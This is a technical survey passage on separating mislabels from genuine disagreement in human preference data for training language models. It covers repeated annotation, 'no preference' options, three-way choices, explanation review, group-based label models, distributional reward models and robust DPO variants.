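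Repeats also help show whether an individual label is a mistake. In the population that slips 10% of the time, 75% of single votes for B come from people who really prefer B, and the rest are slips. Among people who vote for B twice, 96% really prefer it. A developer who asked Ben and Cleo again could be much more confident about keeping Ben's label.

But $\tau$ does not determine how large the minority is. Imagine that 52% of annotators always choose A, 12% always choose B, and 36% have no preference and flip a coin each time. The record is again 70/30, because half of the coin flippers' 36% goes to A. One person's two answers differ 18% of the time, since only the coin flippers change their answers and they do so half the time. This population therefore produces the same pairs of answers as the camps of 75% and 25%, although its committed minority is about half as large and nobody in it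 makes a mistake. A developer who looks only at the repeated answers might attribute the coin flippers' indifference to carelessness.

### Allowing "no preference"

A "no preference" button distinguishes these two populations, because 36% press it in one and nobody does in the other. The share who press it is $\alpha$, and the share choosing A minus the share choosing B is $\mu$. But asking each person only once doesn't reveal $\tau$, because the random choosers and the two fixed camps in the 50/50 example still produce the same split of answers.

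The forced-choice model optimistically assumes that people without a preference are equally likely to choose either response. They may well favor the longer response, or the one on the left, and Saravanan and colleagues show that in this case even the direction of the average preference can't be recovered from the data. Suppose 30% of annotators prefer the short necklace answer and the other 70% don't care, so they click the long one because it looks like more work went into it. The data would then favor the long answer 70/30, even though nobody prefers it.

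A single button for not choosing also combines different reasons. An annotator may find the two responses equally good, or may be unable to compare them because the prompt doesn't say, for example, whom a necklace is for. Separate buttons would show how often each happens, which is useful because only the second case calls for a clearer prompt.

Developers can determine all three quantities from one collection instead of two if the same people answer twice with the button available both times. The repeated answers also show whether the same people keep declining to choose, which would suggest that they consistently find the responses comparable rather than that their attention lapsed.

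All of this assumes that people press the button when they have no strict preference. Some may press it to save effort. Others may pick a response even without a strict preference, like the annotators with "non-attitudes" whom Ghafouri and colleagues describe.

### When repeated answers mislead

A stable answer is not always a considered preference. An annotator who thinks the left button means "worse" will give the same wrong answer every time, and the mistake will count toward $\tau$. Saravanan and colleagues acknowledge that $\tau$ may reflect different readings of the task as well as different values. Repeats cannot show which readings of the task the guidelines allow.

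Questions with a known answer can catch some of these mistakes. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated how similar two responses were, and in a few pairs the responses were identical. Raters gave these pairs the top score in 46 of 48 judgments. Someone who consistently read the scale backwards would have given them the lowest score. Such items require a right answer, so they can show that Ben understands the buttons but not that Ben understood a particular prompt.

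Memory makes answers look more stable than they are. If half of the annotators in the population with one shared noisy preference remember their first click and repeat it, the rate at which one person's answers differ falls from 42% to 21%. The gap is then 21 points, close to the 24 points for the camps of 75% and 25%, even though the annotators in this population have no lasting differences of opinion.

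The order of the responses also matters. An annotator who always clicks on the left seems to have a firm preference if the pair appears in the same order both times. If the order is reversed for the repeat, that annotator's answer always changes, which makes $\tau$ look too small. Randomizing the order for each showing makes the annotator's answers coin flips, as the model assumes. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity* reversed the order and left a substantial delay before the repeat. This is a sensible check for similarity ratings because order should not affect them.

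A longer delay between repeated questions makes annotators less likely to remember their first answer, but gives them more time to change their minds. Quispe-Torreblanca and Birnbaum (2018) describe a theory of choice that separates lasting differences among people, real changes of mind, and random errors that occur even when the same question is repeated within a short time. This suggests asking the same question twice in one session and again in a later one. Someone who prefers A on Monday and B on Thursday, and reports both correctly, has not mislabeled anything. With only two widely spaced answers, a developer would count that change of mind together with random errors.

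People may also change how they do the whole task. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), annotators rated how subjective texts were and later rated 250 of them again. In the second round, two annotators' scores had a correlation of 0.68 with each other, but only 0.58 and 0.42 with their own earlier scores. At face value, each annotator agreed more with the other than with their own earlier ratings, which cannot happen if people answer the same way both times. Their understanding of the task had probably changed between rounds.

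*Ambiguous Images With Human Judgments for Robust Visual Event Classification* (2022) repeated some of its ratings after five months and got results closer to what the theory predicts. The rank correlation was 0.79 between one person's two sets of ratings and about 0.67 between different people. Some of the apparent disagreement between people was therefore each person's own inconsistency, and some was lasting disagreement.

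*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes a small test of whether people repeat their choices between language model responses. Ten participants compared the same stored pairs again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. Choices they had first marked "slightly better" were so inconsistent that the researchers tested their models only on the "much better" choices. This supports the idea that disagreements are more stable when both sides have significant preferences, as in those Zhang and colleagues counted. Ten people are too few to settle it, and consistency alone cannot show whether two people who disagree strongly would both stand by their choices.

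Saravanan and colleagues tested their method only on synthetic data generated from the model their proofs assume. The simulated annotators have no memory or fatigue, and they always draw both answers from the same distribution. The experiments confirm the algebra but provide no evidence about how real annotators behave.

### How many repeats it takes

The paper bases its rule for handling disagreement on its estimates of $\alpha$ and $\tau$. If $\alpha$ is above a threshold, the developer should ask for richer feedback or leave the pair undecided. If $\alpha$ is low but $\tau$ is above a threshold, the model should personalize. If both are low, the developer may treat the disagreement as noise.

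Suppose a developer wants to be 95% sure of getting all of 100 questions right, and every true value is at least 0.15 from its threshold. The paper's guarantee then requires, for each question, about 13,400 people who answer twice, 53,400 anonymous labels and 835 answers with the button available. Over 100 questions, the repeated answers alone come to 1.34 million pairs.

These numbers are sufficient, but far larger than necessary. They come from an inequality that holds for any bounded quantity, and the proof limits the error to half the distance to the threshold, when limiting it to the whole distance would be enough. If $\mu$ is already well known, a standard normal approximation gives roughly 540 repeated pairs per question for a similar level of confidence about $\tau$. That is still more than the 227 workers MultiPref had in total.

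The simulations used far fewer repeats, at most 64 per question, and thresholds of 0.15. Saravanan and colleagues report that repeats and the button together reliably recovered all three outcomes. However, their variance formula gives a standard error of about 0.12 in $\tau$ at 64 repeats, so about one in seven questions with a true $\tau$ of 0.02 would still exceed the threshold.

A developer who needs only an average over many questions needs far fewer answers per question. With 2,000 questions, each answered twice by one person and once by another, the average gap would be accurate to within about 3 points, provided the rates are similar to those for the camps of 75% and 25% and enough different people take part. A developer could do this separately for medical advice, politics and coding to learn where noise filtering is most likely to remove sincere views. These averages would not show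 which individual questions are contested.

The threshold can cause the rule to treat a small minority's consistent preference as noise. If a share $s$ of annotators always prefers B and everyone else always prefers A, then $\tau = 4s(1-s)$. A minority of 4% just exceeds a threshold of 0.15, but a minority of 2% has a $\tau$ of about 0.08, so the rule treats it as noise, even though every member might give the same answer a hundred times in a row. A low $\tau$ therefore means that few people differ, or that they differ only slightly, but it doesn't prove that those who differ are mistaken.

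### Choosing among three responses

Repe
ated labels require developers to know which labels came from the same person. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2025) shows that when each person answers only once and anonymously, developers may be able to recover the whole distribution of preferences in the population if people choose among three responses, but not if they choose between two.

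Their analysis gives each response a list of known features $\psi$, such as its relevance, detail and style. Each annotator has a list of weights $v$, and an annotator's score for a response is the weighted sum $v \cdot \psi$. Choices follow the Bradley–Terry model with that annotator's own scores. Now suppose half of the population has weights $v$ and the other half has exactly the opposite weights, $-v$. If the two responses differ by $t$ in the first group's scores, they differ by $-t$ in the second group's, and the share choosing the first response is

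$$\tfrac12\sigma(t) + \tfrac12\sigma(-t) = \tfrac12$$

A population evenly divided between people with opposite weights produces the same data as one in which everyone has weights of zero and is therefore indifferent. This holds for every pair of responses to every prompt, so comparing the results of different questions doesn't help. The same problem arises in any population that contains two groups of equal size with opposite weights, because replacing them with the same number of indifferent people would not change any pairwise share.

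With three options, divided annotators choose differently from indifferent ones. Suppose the necklace question has a long, a medium and a short answer. Half of the annotators score them 2, 0 and −2, and the other half score them −2, 0 and 2. Every pair of answers still splits 50/50, but when people pick their favorite of all three, the long and short answers each get about 44% of the choices and the medium one gets only 12%. Indifferent annotators would choose each answer a third of the time. Both groups find the medium answer acceptable but seldom pick it as their favorite, and comparisons of two responses never show this.

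The general result comes from a 2012 theorem in econometrics by Fox, Kim, Ryan and Bajari. With an unlimited number of annotators, one choice from each is enough to determine the distribution of weights, under four conditions:

- Each choice is among at least three responses.
- The responses vary enough in all of their features, including by small amounts, to reveal each weight's effect.
- The prompts and responses that people see are unrelated to their preferences.
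- Extreme weights are rare enough that the averages of the weights' powers determine the distribution, as they do for a normal distribution.

Developers might easily break the condition on which annotators see which examples. If annotators choose their own topics, or write their own prompts as they do in some datasets, the people who judge medical answers may differ from those who judge jokes.

The result also depends on the formula for individual choices, which assumes that one person's odds between the long and the medium answer stay the same whether or not the short one is available. If everyone had the same scores, a 50/50 split on every pair would then mean that each of the three answers is chosen a third of the time, so a shortage of medium choices points to different types of people. If individuals don't follow this rule, the shortage could have another cause. The formula also doesn't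 fit an annotator who slips at random 10% of the time, however clear the choice. Saravanan and colleagues don't rely on the formula, but they need the same person to answer twice.

Chidambaram and colleagues tested the idea on simulated users with three personalities, two of which were exact opposites. Each user made one choice between short descriptions of behavior, such as "act wild and crazy". They then trained several language models to suit different groups and measured how well the best model for each group predicted that group's choices.

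| Training data | Personality 1 | Its opposite | Personality 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known personalities, much more data | 76% | 77% | 71% |
| Unknown personalities, three options | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Unknown personalities, two options | 52% | 55% | 65% |
| One DPO model for everybody | 53% | 51% | 67% |

Adding a third response helped most with the two opposite personalities, as the theory predicts. Even so, the models stayed far below the performance possible when the personalities were known. Part of the gain may have come from the extra information in a choice among three responses rather than two. A simpler method that grouped users by the text they preferred also improved by one or two points.

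Two-way comparisons can still work if each person makes many of them and the developer knows which ones came from the same person. Chidambaram and colleagues show that enough varied pairs, at least as many as there are features, determine the weight a person gives each feature. Their proof assumes the exact probability of that person's choice on each pair is known. A single label doesn't provide that probability, so a real annotator would have to answer many more questions, or the same ones repeatedly.

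Information about annotators may be useful even when developers cannot work out anyone's exact preferences from it. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) also finds that developers cannot learn the average reward across user types, which it argues is the best target for a single model, from anonymous comparisons. But it reports that even minimal information about annotators improves training. If a dataset included an anonymous identifier for each annotator, developers could see that Ben keeps choosing short answers, while Cleo did so only once.

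## Methods for sorting mislabels from disagreement

An annotator identifier could separate Ben's label from Cleo's. Researchers have also used written explanations, repeated answers, group membership, the spread of a model's predicted scores, and contradictions between labels. Most of this work is on classification, where people assign texts to categories such as "sexist" and "not sexist", so it's unclear how well the methods work for preference pairs.

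### Explanations and review

If Cleo had written "covers everything a buyer should think about" beside a vote for the short necklace answer, anyone could have seen that the vote was a mistake. *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) presents a dataset built on the idea that an annotator's written reason can reveal a mislabel. Its task is natural language inference (NLI), which means deciding whether a premise makes a hypothesis true (entailment), makes it false (contradiction) or leaves it open (neutral).

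Four annotators labeled 500 items. They could give an item more than one label, and they wrote a one-sentence explanation for each label, 1,933 in total. At least a month later, they reviewed all the explanations, including their own, without names attached, and marked whether each one made sense for its label. A label counts as valid if at least one person who gave it confirmed their own explanation, however few people chose it. Otherwise it counts as an error.

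In one item, the premise says that a newspaper's price for preprints might be as low as 5 or 6 cents, and the hypothesis says that preprints can cost as much as $5. Two annotators chose neutral because the premise gives no upper limit. A third chose entailment, apparently after misreading the price, and rejected their own explanation on review. The fourth chose contradiction because the text mentions cents, not dollars, and later rejected their own explanation too, even though two of the others thought it made sense.

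Both rejected labels count as errors, but the annotator who chose contradiction may have changed their mind. Annotators could read everyone's explanations while judging their own, so this person may have found the argument for neutral more convincing. The procedure cannot distinguish this from correcting a slip. It also treats "I don't know" as a failure to confirm.

Annotators confirmed 89% of their own explanations. Counting each label once per item, 129 of 878 labels (15%) were errors. Removing them raised Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement, from 0.35 to 0.50 and still left an average of 1.5 valid labels per item. So errors explained part of the disagreement, but much of it remained. The items came from a collection that previous annotators had disagreed about, so these rates don't describe ordinary data.

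Weber-Genzel and colleagues then tested whether automatic detectors could find the errors. This is harder than finding artificially flipped labels, because the errors are real and are mixed with real disagreements. Each detector ranked the 878 labels from most to least suspicious. Average precision measures how close to the top the errors ranked, and a random order scores 14.7%.

| Detector | Evidence used | Average precision | Errors in the top 100 |
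|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | None | 14.7% | 15 |
| GPT-3.5 | Explanations | 17.6% | 21 |
| Metadata Archaeology | Training losses, compared with those of known errors | 17.7% | 18 |
| Datamaps | Average probability of the label during training | 22.8% | 24 |
| GPT-4 | Explanations | 31.3% | 46 |
| Crowd count | How many of 100 crowd workers chose the label | 32.5% | 35 |
| Annotator count | How many of the four annotators chose the label | 40.8% | 42 |
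| Peer approval, averaged | Other annotators' approval per explanation | 42.2% | 46 |
| Peer approval, total | Other annotators' approval of all explanations | 46.5% | 47 |

Datamaps is the most relevant method for robust preference training because both rely on nearly the same signal. It trains a small language model on the labels and ranks them as more suspicious the lower the probability the model gave them. Only about 24 of the 100 most suspicious labels were errors, while around half were valid labels for items with several valid answers. By comparison, 93% of the labels that Hölder-DPO listed in the film-review experiment were flips. The small dataset may explain part of the difference, since a model can learn little from 500 items about which labels to expect. But the result fits the concern that a low probability mostly indicates an unusual label.

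Counting annotators worked much better, although this follows partly from the definition of an error. If everyone rejected 11% of their own explanations at random, a label given by one annotator would be an error 11% of the time, but a label given by two would be an error only about 1% of the time, because both would have to reject it. Rare labels would then look worse even if the people who gave them were just as careful. Averaged peer approval doesn't have this advantage and still scores 42.2%, which is better evidence that people can recognize each other's errors. The best result, 50.4%, came from ranking labels by annotator count and breaking ties with Datamaps, so a model's probabilities may be useful once there are several labels per item.

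GPT-4 was the strongest automatic detector. GPT-3.5 also had access to the explanations but did little better than chance, so access alone wasn't enough. Today's models are much more capable than GPT-4 and may well judge explanations better.

*VariErr*'s second round resembles the repeated questions discussed in the previous section, and *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) uses it to study consistency within and between annotators. But approving an explanation differs from choosing the label again. Ana could agree that "the list is padding" is a sensible reason to pick the short answer and still pick the long one every time.

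Review by the original annotator suits preference data well, because nobody else knows which preference the label was meant to express. The main obstacle is the time it takes. Each annotator spent about 26 hours on the first round and 15 on the second, and together they spent 164 hours on 500 items. At that pace, the roughly 10,000 pairs in MultiPref would take about 3,300 hours, and comparing two long responses is probably slower than judging two sentences.

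### Review by an outside expert

Pandya, Moosavi and Maynard (2024), in *Exploring the Influence of Label Aggregation on Minority Voices*, used a less labor-intensive form of review. They sampled 200 posts on which annotators disagreed, 100 from each of two datasets about sexism. One expert classified each disagreement as valid, meaning that someone could explain and justify the minority label, or as noise from causes such as inattention or misunderstanding.

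The expert judged 69% of the disagreements valid in the first dataset and 76% in the second. Each figure comes from a sample of 100, so the margin of error is about 9 points either way. In the second dataset, annotators had to choose a single category from a detailed list, and most valid disagreements arose because several categories fit the post. Two people with the same opinion of a post could therefore label it differently. This happens in preference data too, when an annotator likes both responses but has to pick one.

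Pandya and colleagues also asked GPT-3.5 whether the minority labels were valid, and its answers matched the expert's 87% of the time. Calling every minority label valid would have matched the expert about 73% of the time, so the model improved on that baseline by about 14 percentage points.

The larger difficulty is that a mistaken label can still be easy to justify. An expert who reads Cleo's vote for the short necklace answer will think of a good reason for it and call it valid. An expert may also reject a sincere label. For the post "Ugly women don't count", one of three annotators chose "none" (not sexist), and the expert called that label noise because the post promotes harmful attitudes. The annotator may have clicked carelessly or may not have considered the post sexist. The expert can judge whether a label is defensible, but not whether the annotator meant it.

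### Repeated answers

*The Disagreement Deconvolution* (Gordon, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) defines a person's primary label as the one that person would give most often if asked about the same item repeatedly, which avoids judging anyone's reasons. A label from the same person that differs from it is a slip or an occasional inconsistency, and a primary label is valid even if nobody else shares it.

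Their method has three steps:

1. Estimate the flip probability, which is the chance that a recorded label differs from the person's primary label. Many crowdsourced datasets repeat some questions as attention checks, and these repeats supply the estimate. For datasets without repeats, the researchers approximate it with a matrix factorization that looks for regular patterns in who gave which label.
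2. Use the flip probability to work backwards from the recorded labels to the distribution of primary labels.
3. Score a model against each annotator's primary label instead of against one majority verdict.

In the previous section's example, 70% of recorded labels favor response A, and people who answer twice contradict themselves 18% of the time. The flip probability is therefore 10%, and A is the primary label of 75% of people. rDPO corrects for flips in the same way, but this method estimates the flip rate from how often people contradict themselves, so a stable minority doesn't raise it.

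Gordon and colleagues apply the method to evaluation. On a common toxic comment detection task, classifiers reach a ROC AUC of 0.95, meaning they have a 95% chance of scoring a randomly chosen toxic comment higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. When the researchers scored against primary labels instead, even a hypothetical classifier that predicted every majority verdict reached only 0.73. The correction made little difference for tasks such as recognizing objects in images. One would expect this contrast if people hold stable but different views of toxicity and mostly agree about what is in a picture.

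The method would also make the harm to a minority more visible. In the earlier example, where 800 annotators prefer a concise answer and 200 prefer a detailed one, a model that always predicts "concise" would score 100% on the filtered test set but 80% against primary labels.

The method's accuracy depends on why people contradict themselves. If some annotators have no preference and answer at random, the method treats their changing answers as slips and assigns these people to one side or the other. In the previous section's example of coin flippers, this would roughly double the apparent size of the minority. The method also accepts consistent mistakes, such as reading the buttons backwards, as primary labels. Since flips are probably more common on difficult items, using a single flip probability for the whole dataset will correct easy items too much and hard ones too little.

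### Group membership

Few preference datasets contain repeated answers, but some record facts about the annotators. *NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) uses this information to separate unreliable annotators from groups that systematically disagree. Older methods for combining labels assume each item has one correct answer and lower an annotator's estimated competence for departing from it, much as the method of Cao and colleagues does for preferences. *NUTMEG* instead allows each group to have its own correct answer.

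The model describes how a label arises:

1. Each item has one true label per group. Before any data come in, all labels are equally likely.
2. Each annotator has a competence, which is the probability of making a real attempt at an item.
3. An annotator who makes an attempt gives the group's true label.
4. An annotator who doesn't make an attempt picks a label according to personal habit, such as always clicking the first option.

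Fitting the model means estimating the groups' labels and the annotators' competence together. An annotator who makes a real attempt 80% of the time and otherwise picks one of two labels at random gives the group's label 90% of the time, so one vote supports that label with odds of 9 to 1. An annotator who makes a real attempt only 20% of the time gives the group's label 60% of the time, and the odds drop to 1.5 to 1. One careful annotator can therefore outweigh several careless ones from the same group.

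Ivey and colleagues tested this on synthetic data with 150 annotators, 80% in a majority group and 20% in a minority group. Each of the 500 items received five labels. As the share of items on which the groups disagreed rose, older methods became worse at recovering the minority's labels, while *NUTMEG* recovered most of them and remained accurate for the majority. Its competence estimates correlated with the true values at 0.81, compared with 0.58 for MACE, its closest predecessor.

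Accuracy was lower for the minority than for the majority, as one would expect given how few labels the minority contributes. With five labels per item and a minority of 20%, about a third of items have no minority label, and another 41% have exactly one. *NUTMEG* can make an educated guess at a missing group label from other items on which the remaining groups gave the same answer. Where a group has only one label, the model has to rely on that annotator's record on other items. When the groups almost never disagreed, the model overestimated how often they did, so it mistook some careless labels for group differences.

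The synthetic annotators also follow the model's own assumptions, including the assumption that everyone in a group has the same opinion. Ivey and colleagues acknowledge that real groups vary internally, and they use the word "spam" for any departure from the group's label, whether or not it is careless. The method therefore treats dissent within a group as error, which is a serious limitation for preference data. If most of Ben's age group likes long answers, his consistent choice of short ones lowers his estimated competence. In a further experiment with real data, classifiers trained on *NUTMEG*'s labels did better than those trained on traditionally combined labels, but better predictions don't show whether the discarded labels were mistakes.

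Developers could group annotators by their choices instead of their demographics, an option Ivey and colleagues mention. Ben would then probably end up in a group of people who prefer short answers. So would anyone who likes long answers but has reversed the buttons, because their labels show the same pattern. Grouping by behavior therefore works best after developers have used questions with known answers to find people who misunderstood the task.

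### Models that predict a spread of scores

The methods described so far need extra information about the annotators, but distributional preference learning (Siththaranjan et al.) can work with ordinary preference pairs. It predicts the range of scores a response might get from different people or under different criteria, rather than a single score.

One version describes the scores for response $a$ by a normal distribution with mean $\mu_a$ and standard deviation $\sigma_a$. The predicted chance that $a$ beats $b$ is

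$$p(a \succ b) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_a-\mu_b}{\sqrt{\sigma_a^2+\sigma_b^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, and training maximizes the probability of the recorded labels. A second version assigns a probability to each of several fixed scores, so it can also represent a population with one group at each end of the scale.

A single pair gives little information about the spread. A 70/30 split implies only that the fraction in the formula is about 0.52, which could come from a small difference in means with a small spread or a large difference with a large spread. The model has to learn the spread from many comparisons. A response that people either love or hate will sometimes beat excellent responses and sometimes lose to poor ones, and a wide distribution fits this pattern better than a narrow one.

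To summarize a whole dataset, Siththaranjan and colleagues use a measure of explained variance:

$$r^2 = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(\mu)}{\operatorname{Var}(\mu)+\operatorname{mean}(\sigma^2)}$$

The measure is near 1 when scores differ mainly between responses, and lower when the same response would get very different scores depending on hidden context.

They tested the measure on the two halves of Anthropic's HH data, separately and together. With the normal distribution, $r^2$ was 0.89 for the helpfulness half, 0.77 for the harmlessness half and 0.53 for the two combined. The version with fixed scores gave 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. Both versions therefore gave the lowest $r^2$ for the combined data, without using any information about which criterion lay behind each label. Because the two versions give very different values on the same data, the figures are better for comparing datasets than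 for stating what share of the variation is hidden.

The table also covers jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model give a harmful answer when it should refuse. The jailbreak rate is the share of these prompts for which the reward model scores a harmful answer above a safe one. Helpfulness accuracy is how often the reward model agrees with annotators on ordinary requests.

| Reward model | Training data | Jailbreak rate | Helpfulness accuracy |
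|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Normal distribution, mean score | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Normal distribution, cautious score | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Fixed scores, mean score | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Fixed scores, cautious score | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Ranking responses by a cautious score, the first percentile of the predicted distribution, reduced the jailbreak rate. Ranking them by the distribution's mean did worse than the standard model. For a normal distribution, the first percentile is the mean minus about 2.3 standard deviations. A harmful answer with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 2 therefore scores about −2.7, which ranks it below a safe answer with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, which scores about −0.2. The experiment tested only the reward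 models, so it doesn't show how a chatbot trained with the cautious score would behave.

Caution makes sense when low scores indicate danger, but in other cases it can hurt a minority. Suppose information about the Pell Grant is worth 10 to the 20% of students with low incomes and −1, a mild annoyance, to everyone else, while the alternative is worth 0 to all. The grant information has the higher mean (1.2) but the lower first percentile (−1), so a cautious model leaves it out, even if the model has learned everyone's scores perfectly.

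Zhang and colleagues also train reward models to predict distributions, and use more of what annotators recorded. Their version of the normal model converts score differences into labels: a difference below 0.5 is a tie, one between 0.5 and 1.5 is a slight preference, and a larger one is a significant preference. They train the model to match the distribution of labels from all of a pair's annotators. They also allow the two responses' scores to be correlated, since an annotator who likes one of two similar responses will usually like the other.

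They then tested whether the models could identify divisive pairs, on which annotators had significant preferences in opposite directions. They used AUROC, the same measure as Gordon and colleagues' ROC AUC, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen divisive pair gets a higher disagreement score than a randomly chosen non-divisive pair.

| Reward model | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
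| Bradley–Terry, majority labels | 0.458 | 0.482 |
| Normal distribution, Siththaranjan and colleagues' loss | 0.549 | 0.573 |
| Normal distribution, Zhang and colleagues' loss | 0.615 | 0.582 |
| Predicted ratings from 1 to 5 | – | 0.648 |

The best models reach 0.648 at detecting disagreement, about 0.16 higher than standard models. Standard models fall slightly below the 0.5 expected from guessing, so a small difference between the scores they give two responses doesn't indicate that people disagree. The new models are better than guessing but far from reliable, because they still rank the wrong pair higher about a third of the time. On MultiPref, the new loss and the Bradley–Terry model were equally accurate at predicting which response annotators preferred, at about 66%.

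The model that predicts ratings from 1 to 5 also found recognizable disputes in new data. It measures how divisive a response is by multiplying the probability of a 1 by the probability of a 5. Zhang and colleagues used this measure to rank the prompts in WildBench, a benchmark of real user requests, and read the 50 most divisive. In 21 of them, the responses differed over whether to comply or refuse, and in 8 the request was underspecified, so over half had an understandable reason for disagreement.

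### Why spread does not reveal its cause

A wide predicted spread can also come from mistakes, because hidden context includes random error. The normal model describes one person's errors and a population's differences in taste with the same formula.

Random mislabels also lower $r^2$. Suppose everyone agrees about every pair, but 10% of labels are flipped at random. Even the best response then wins only 90% of its comparisons. The model can fit that win rate only if the means are no more than about 1.3 combined standard deviations apart, whereas without the mislabels they could be much further apart. The mislabels therefore make the spread larger relative to the differences in means, even though nobody disagrees.

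Adding more annotators per pair doesn't separate mislabels from disagreement if each person answers only once, because the previous section's three populations with a 70/30 split would all lead a model to predict the same distribution. To learn the cause of a split, the model needs data that differ depending on the cause. If annotators judged the same pair more than once, for instance, the model could learn to predict persistent disagreement instead of total spread.

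### Logical contradictions

Some labels look like errors because they conflict with other information about the same pair. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes a reward model that predicts the probability of each rating from 1 to 9. Part of the method also uses a quality level for each response (good, normal or bad). If the chosen response has a lower level than the rejected one, the researchers call this a logical inconsistency and drop the pair as an annotation error.

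They distinguish such errors from disagreement, which they want to keep. In their example of disagreement, one annotator labels the chosen response good and the rejected one normal, while another labels them good and bad. Both annotators prefer the same response and differ only in how much better they think it is. Opposite choices like Ana's and Ben's don't fit this definition. If each response has a fixed quality level and one level is higher, one of the two opposite votes must count as an error.

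The check would be fairly convincing if each annotator supplied both the preference and the quality levels. Someone who calls the long necklace answer good and the short one normal, then votes for the short one, has probably slipped. But for general data, GPT-4o sets the levels by rating each response on several criteria. People correct them only for tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics. If GPT-4o rates the long necklace answer higher, the filter drops Ben's vote along with Cleo's, even though there is nothing illogical about Ben disagreeing with GPT-4o.

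The filter does little harm or good, because it removes fewer than 0.1% of pairs. Mislabels are surely more common than that. With only three levels, many pairs have both responses at the same level, and the filter can't catch a reversed preference between them. Much of the training data also comes from UltraFeedback, whose preferences are based on a language model's ratings, which would make conflicts with GPT-4o less likely.

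### From categories to preference pairs

Explanations may be even more useful for preferences than for classification, because they can show which criterion an annotator used. For the disputed HH label about snorting cocaine, a note such as "gives less dangerous information" would have shown that the annotator was judging harmlessness. A developer could then store the criterion with the label and wouldn't have to decide whether the label was flipped. Ana's and Ben's explanations would likewise show that they disagree about length.

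Methods that compare several people's labels on the same item are harder to apply to preference data, since most preference datasets have only one label per pair. *NUTMEG* treats every item separately, so it has nothing to compare a single label with and cannot distinguish the group's view from a careless click. A language model could provide a comparison by predicting the group's choice from the text of similar pairs, but a group member with an unusual preference would again look unreliable whenever the prediction was wrong.

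Ghafouri and colleagues test whether a choice stays the same when the two responses swap places, a check that is possible with preference pairs but not with classification.

Because these checks are expensive, a developer could sensibly use a less expensive method to choose which pairs to check. With 10,000 pairs, the developer could use a distributional reward model to select the 500 most divisive, the same number of items as in *VariErr*, then ask the original annotators to compare them again in a different order and explain their choices. The selected pairs wouldn't represent the whole dataset, so the developer should also have annotators repeat a few hundred pairs chosen at random to see how often they make mistakes on pairs that aren't divisive.

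## Training that keeps disagreement, and what it does with errors

A developer who has annotators recheck a few hundred pairs still has to train on the thousands that nobody rechecked. The noise-robust losses described earlier mostly give less weight to labels the model finds improbable. Methods meant to protect minorities instead give more weight to the pairs, or the groups of people, that the model fits badly. The model finds Ben's label and Cleo's label equally improbable, so these methods either suppress both Ben's preference and Cleo's slip or amplify both.

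### Opposite weights under one name

Worst-case DPO trains the model against the least favorable dataset that is still close to the real one:

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{Q:\, D(Q,\hat P)\le\rho} \; \mathbb{E}_{Q}\big[-\log p\,\big]$$

Here $\hat P$ is the recorded dataset, $D$ measures how far another dataset $Q$ is from it, and $\rho$ is the largest distance allowed. *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* develops one version that uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence for $D$ and another that uses the Wasserstein distance, and neither needs group labels. The motivating case is a model whose annotators mostly prefer one kind of answer and whose eventual users prefer another.

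With the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard duality result gives the worst $Q$ explicitly. This $Q$ multiplies each pair's share of the data by a factor proportional to $p^{-1/\tau}$, where $\tau$ is positive and decreases as $\rho$ grows. Dr. DPO's factor is proportional to $p^{1/\beta'}$, so the two methods differ only in the sign of the exponent. Both are called "distributionally robust" because they consider datasets near the recorded one, although Dr. DPO takes the most favorable of them. In Wu and colleagues' toy example, worst-case DPO at $\tau=1$ reverses Dr. DPO's two factors, giving 0.58 to the more probable label and 1.42 to the other.

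The table applies this to two earlier examples: the 1,000 prompts that include 50 requests for a condolence message, and the single pair on which annotators split 70 to 30.

| Loss | Weight at p = 0.5 | Weight at p = 0.1 | Share of total weight on the 50 exceptions | Fitted probability for the 70% side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dr. DPO, β′ = 1 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 5% | 1.00 |
| DPO | 0.5 | 0.9 | 50% | 0.70 |
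| Worst-case DPO, τ = 1 | 1 | 9 | 95% | 0.60 |

If the 50 exceptions really are condolences, worst-case DPO will learn them quickly, while Dr. DPO may hardly notice them. If they are 50 slips, 95% of the training signal in worst-case DPO comes from mistakes. The 70/30 pair has the same problem. Worst-case DPO moves the model toward indifference, which gives a sincere minority more than its share, but if all thirty dissenting votes are slips, it moves the model further from what people want. (Holding $\tau$ at 1 is a simplification. Developers set $\rho$, and $\tau$ then depends on the losses. With a small $\rho$ the factors stay close to 1.)

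Reweighting also cannot help people who are missing from the data. If no low-income user had labeled the Pell Grant responses, every reweighting of the records would still favor leaving the grant out. The Wasserstein version can go a little beyond reweighting because it can replace a recorded example with a similar one. The survey *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists systematically wrong labels among the limitations of worst-case DPO and warns that optimizing for the worst case can make the model less useful on average.

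The paper that introduced the method reports better results than DPO when preferences change between training and testing. In its main example, one reward model labeled the training pairs, and the researchers scored the trained models on different reward objectives. This reasonably simulates a change in users, but no people labeled the data, so it contains no human labeling mistakes.

### Protecting groups instead of pairs

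A single slip attracts less weight if the method raises the weight of whole groups. Ramesh and colleagues (2024) proposed group robust preference optimization, which computes a separate DPO loss on each group's data $D_g$ and trains against the worst weighting of the groups:

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{\alpha} \; \sum_g \alpha_g\, L_{\text{DPO}}(\theta; D_g)$$

The weights $\alpha_g$ are nonnegative and sum to one. This method needs group labels, so developers have to know which dataset each pair belongs to.

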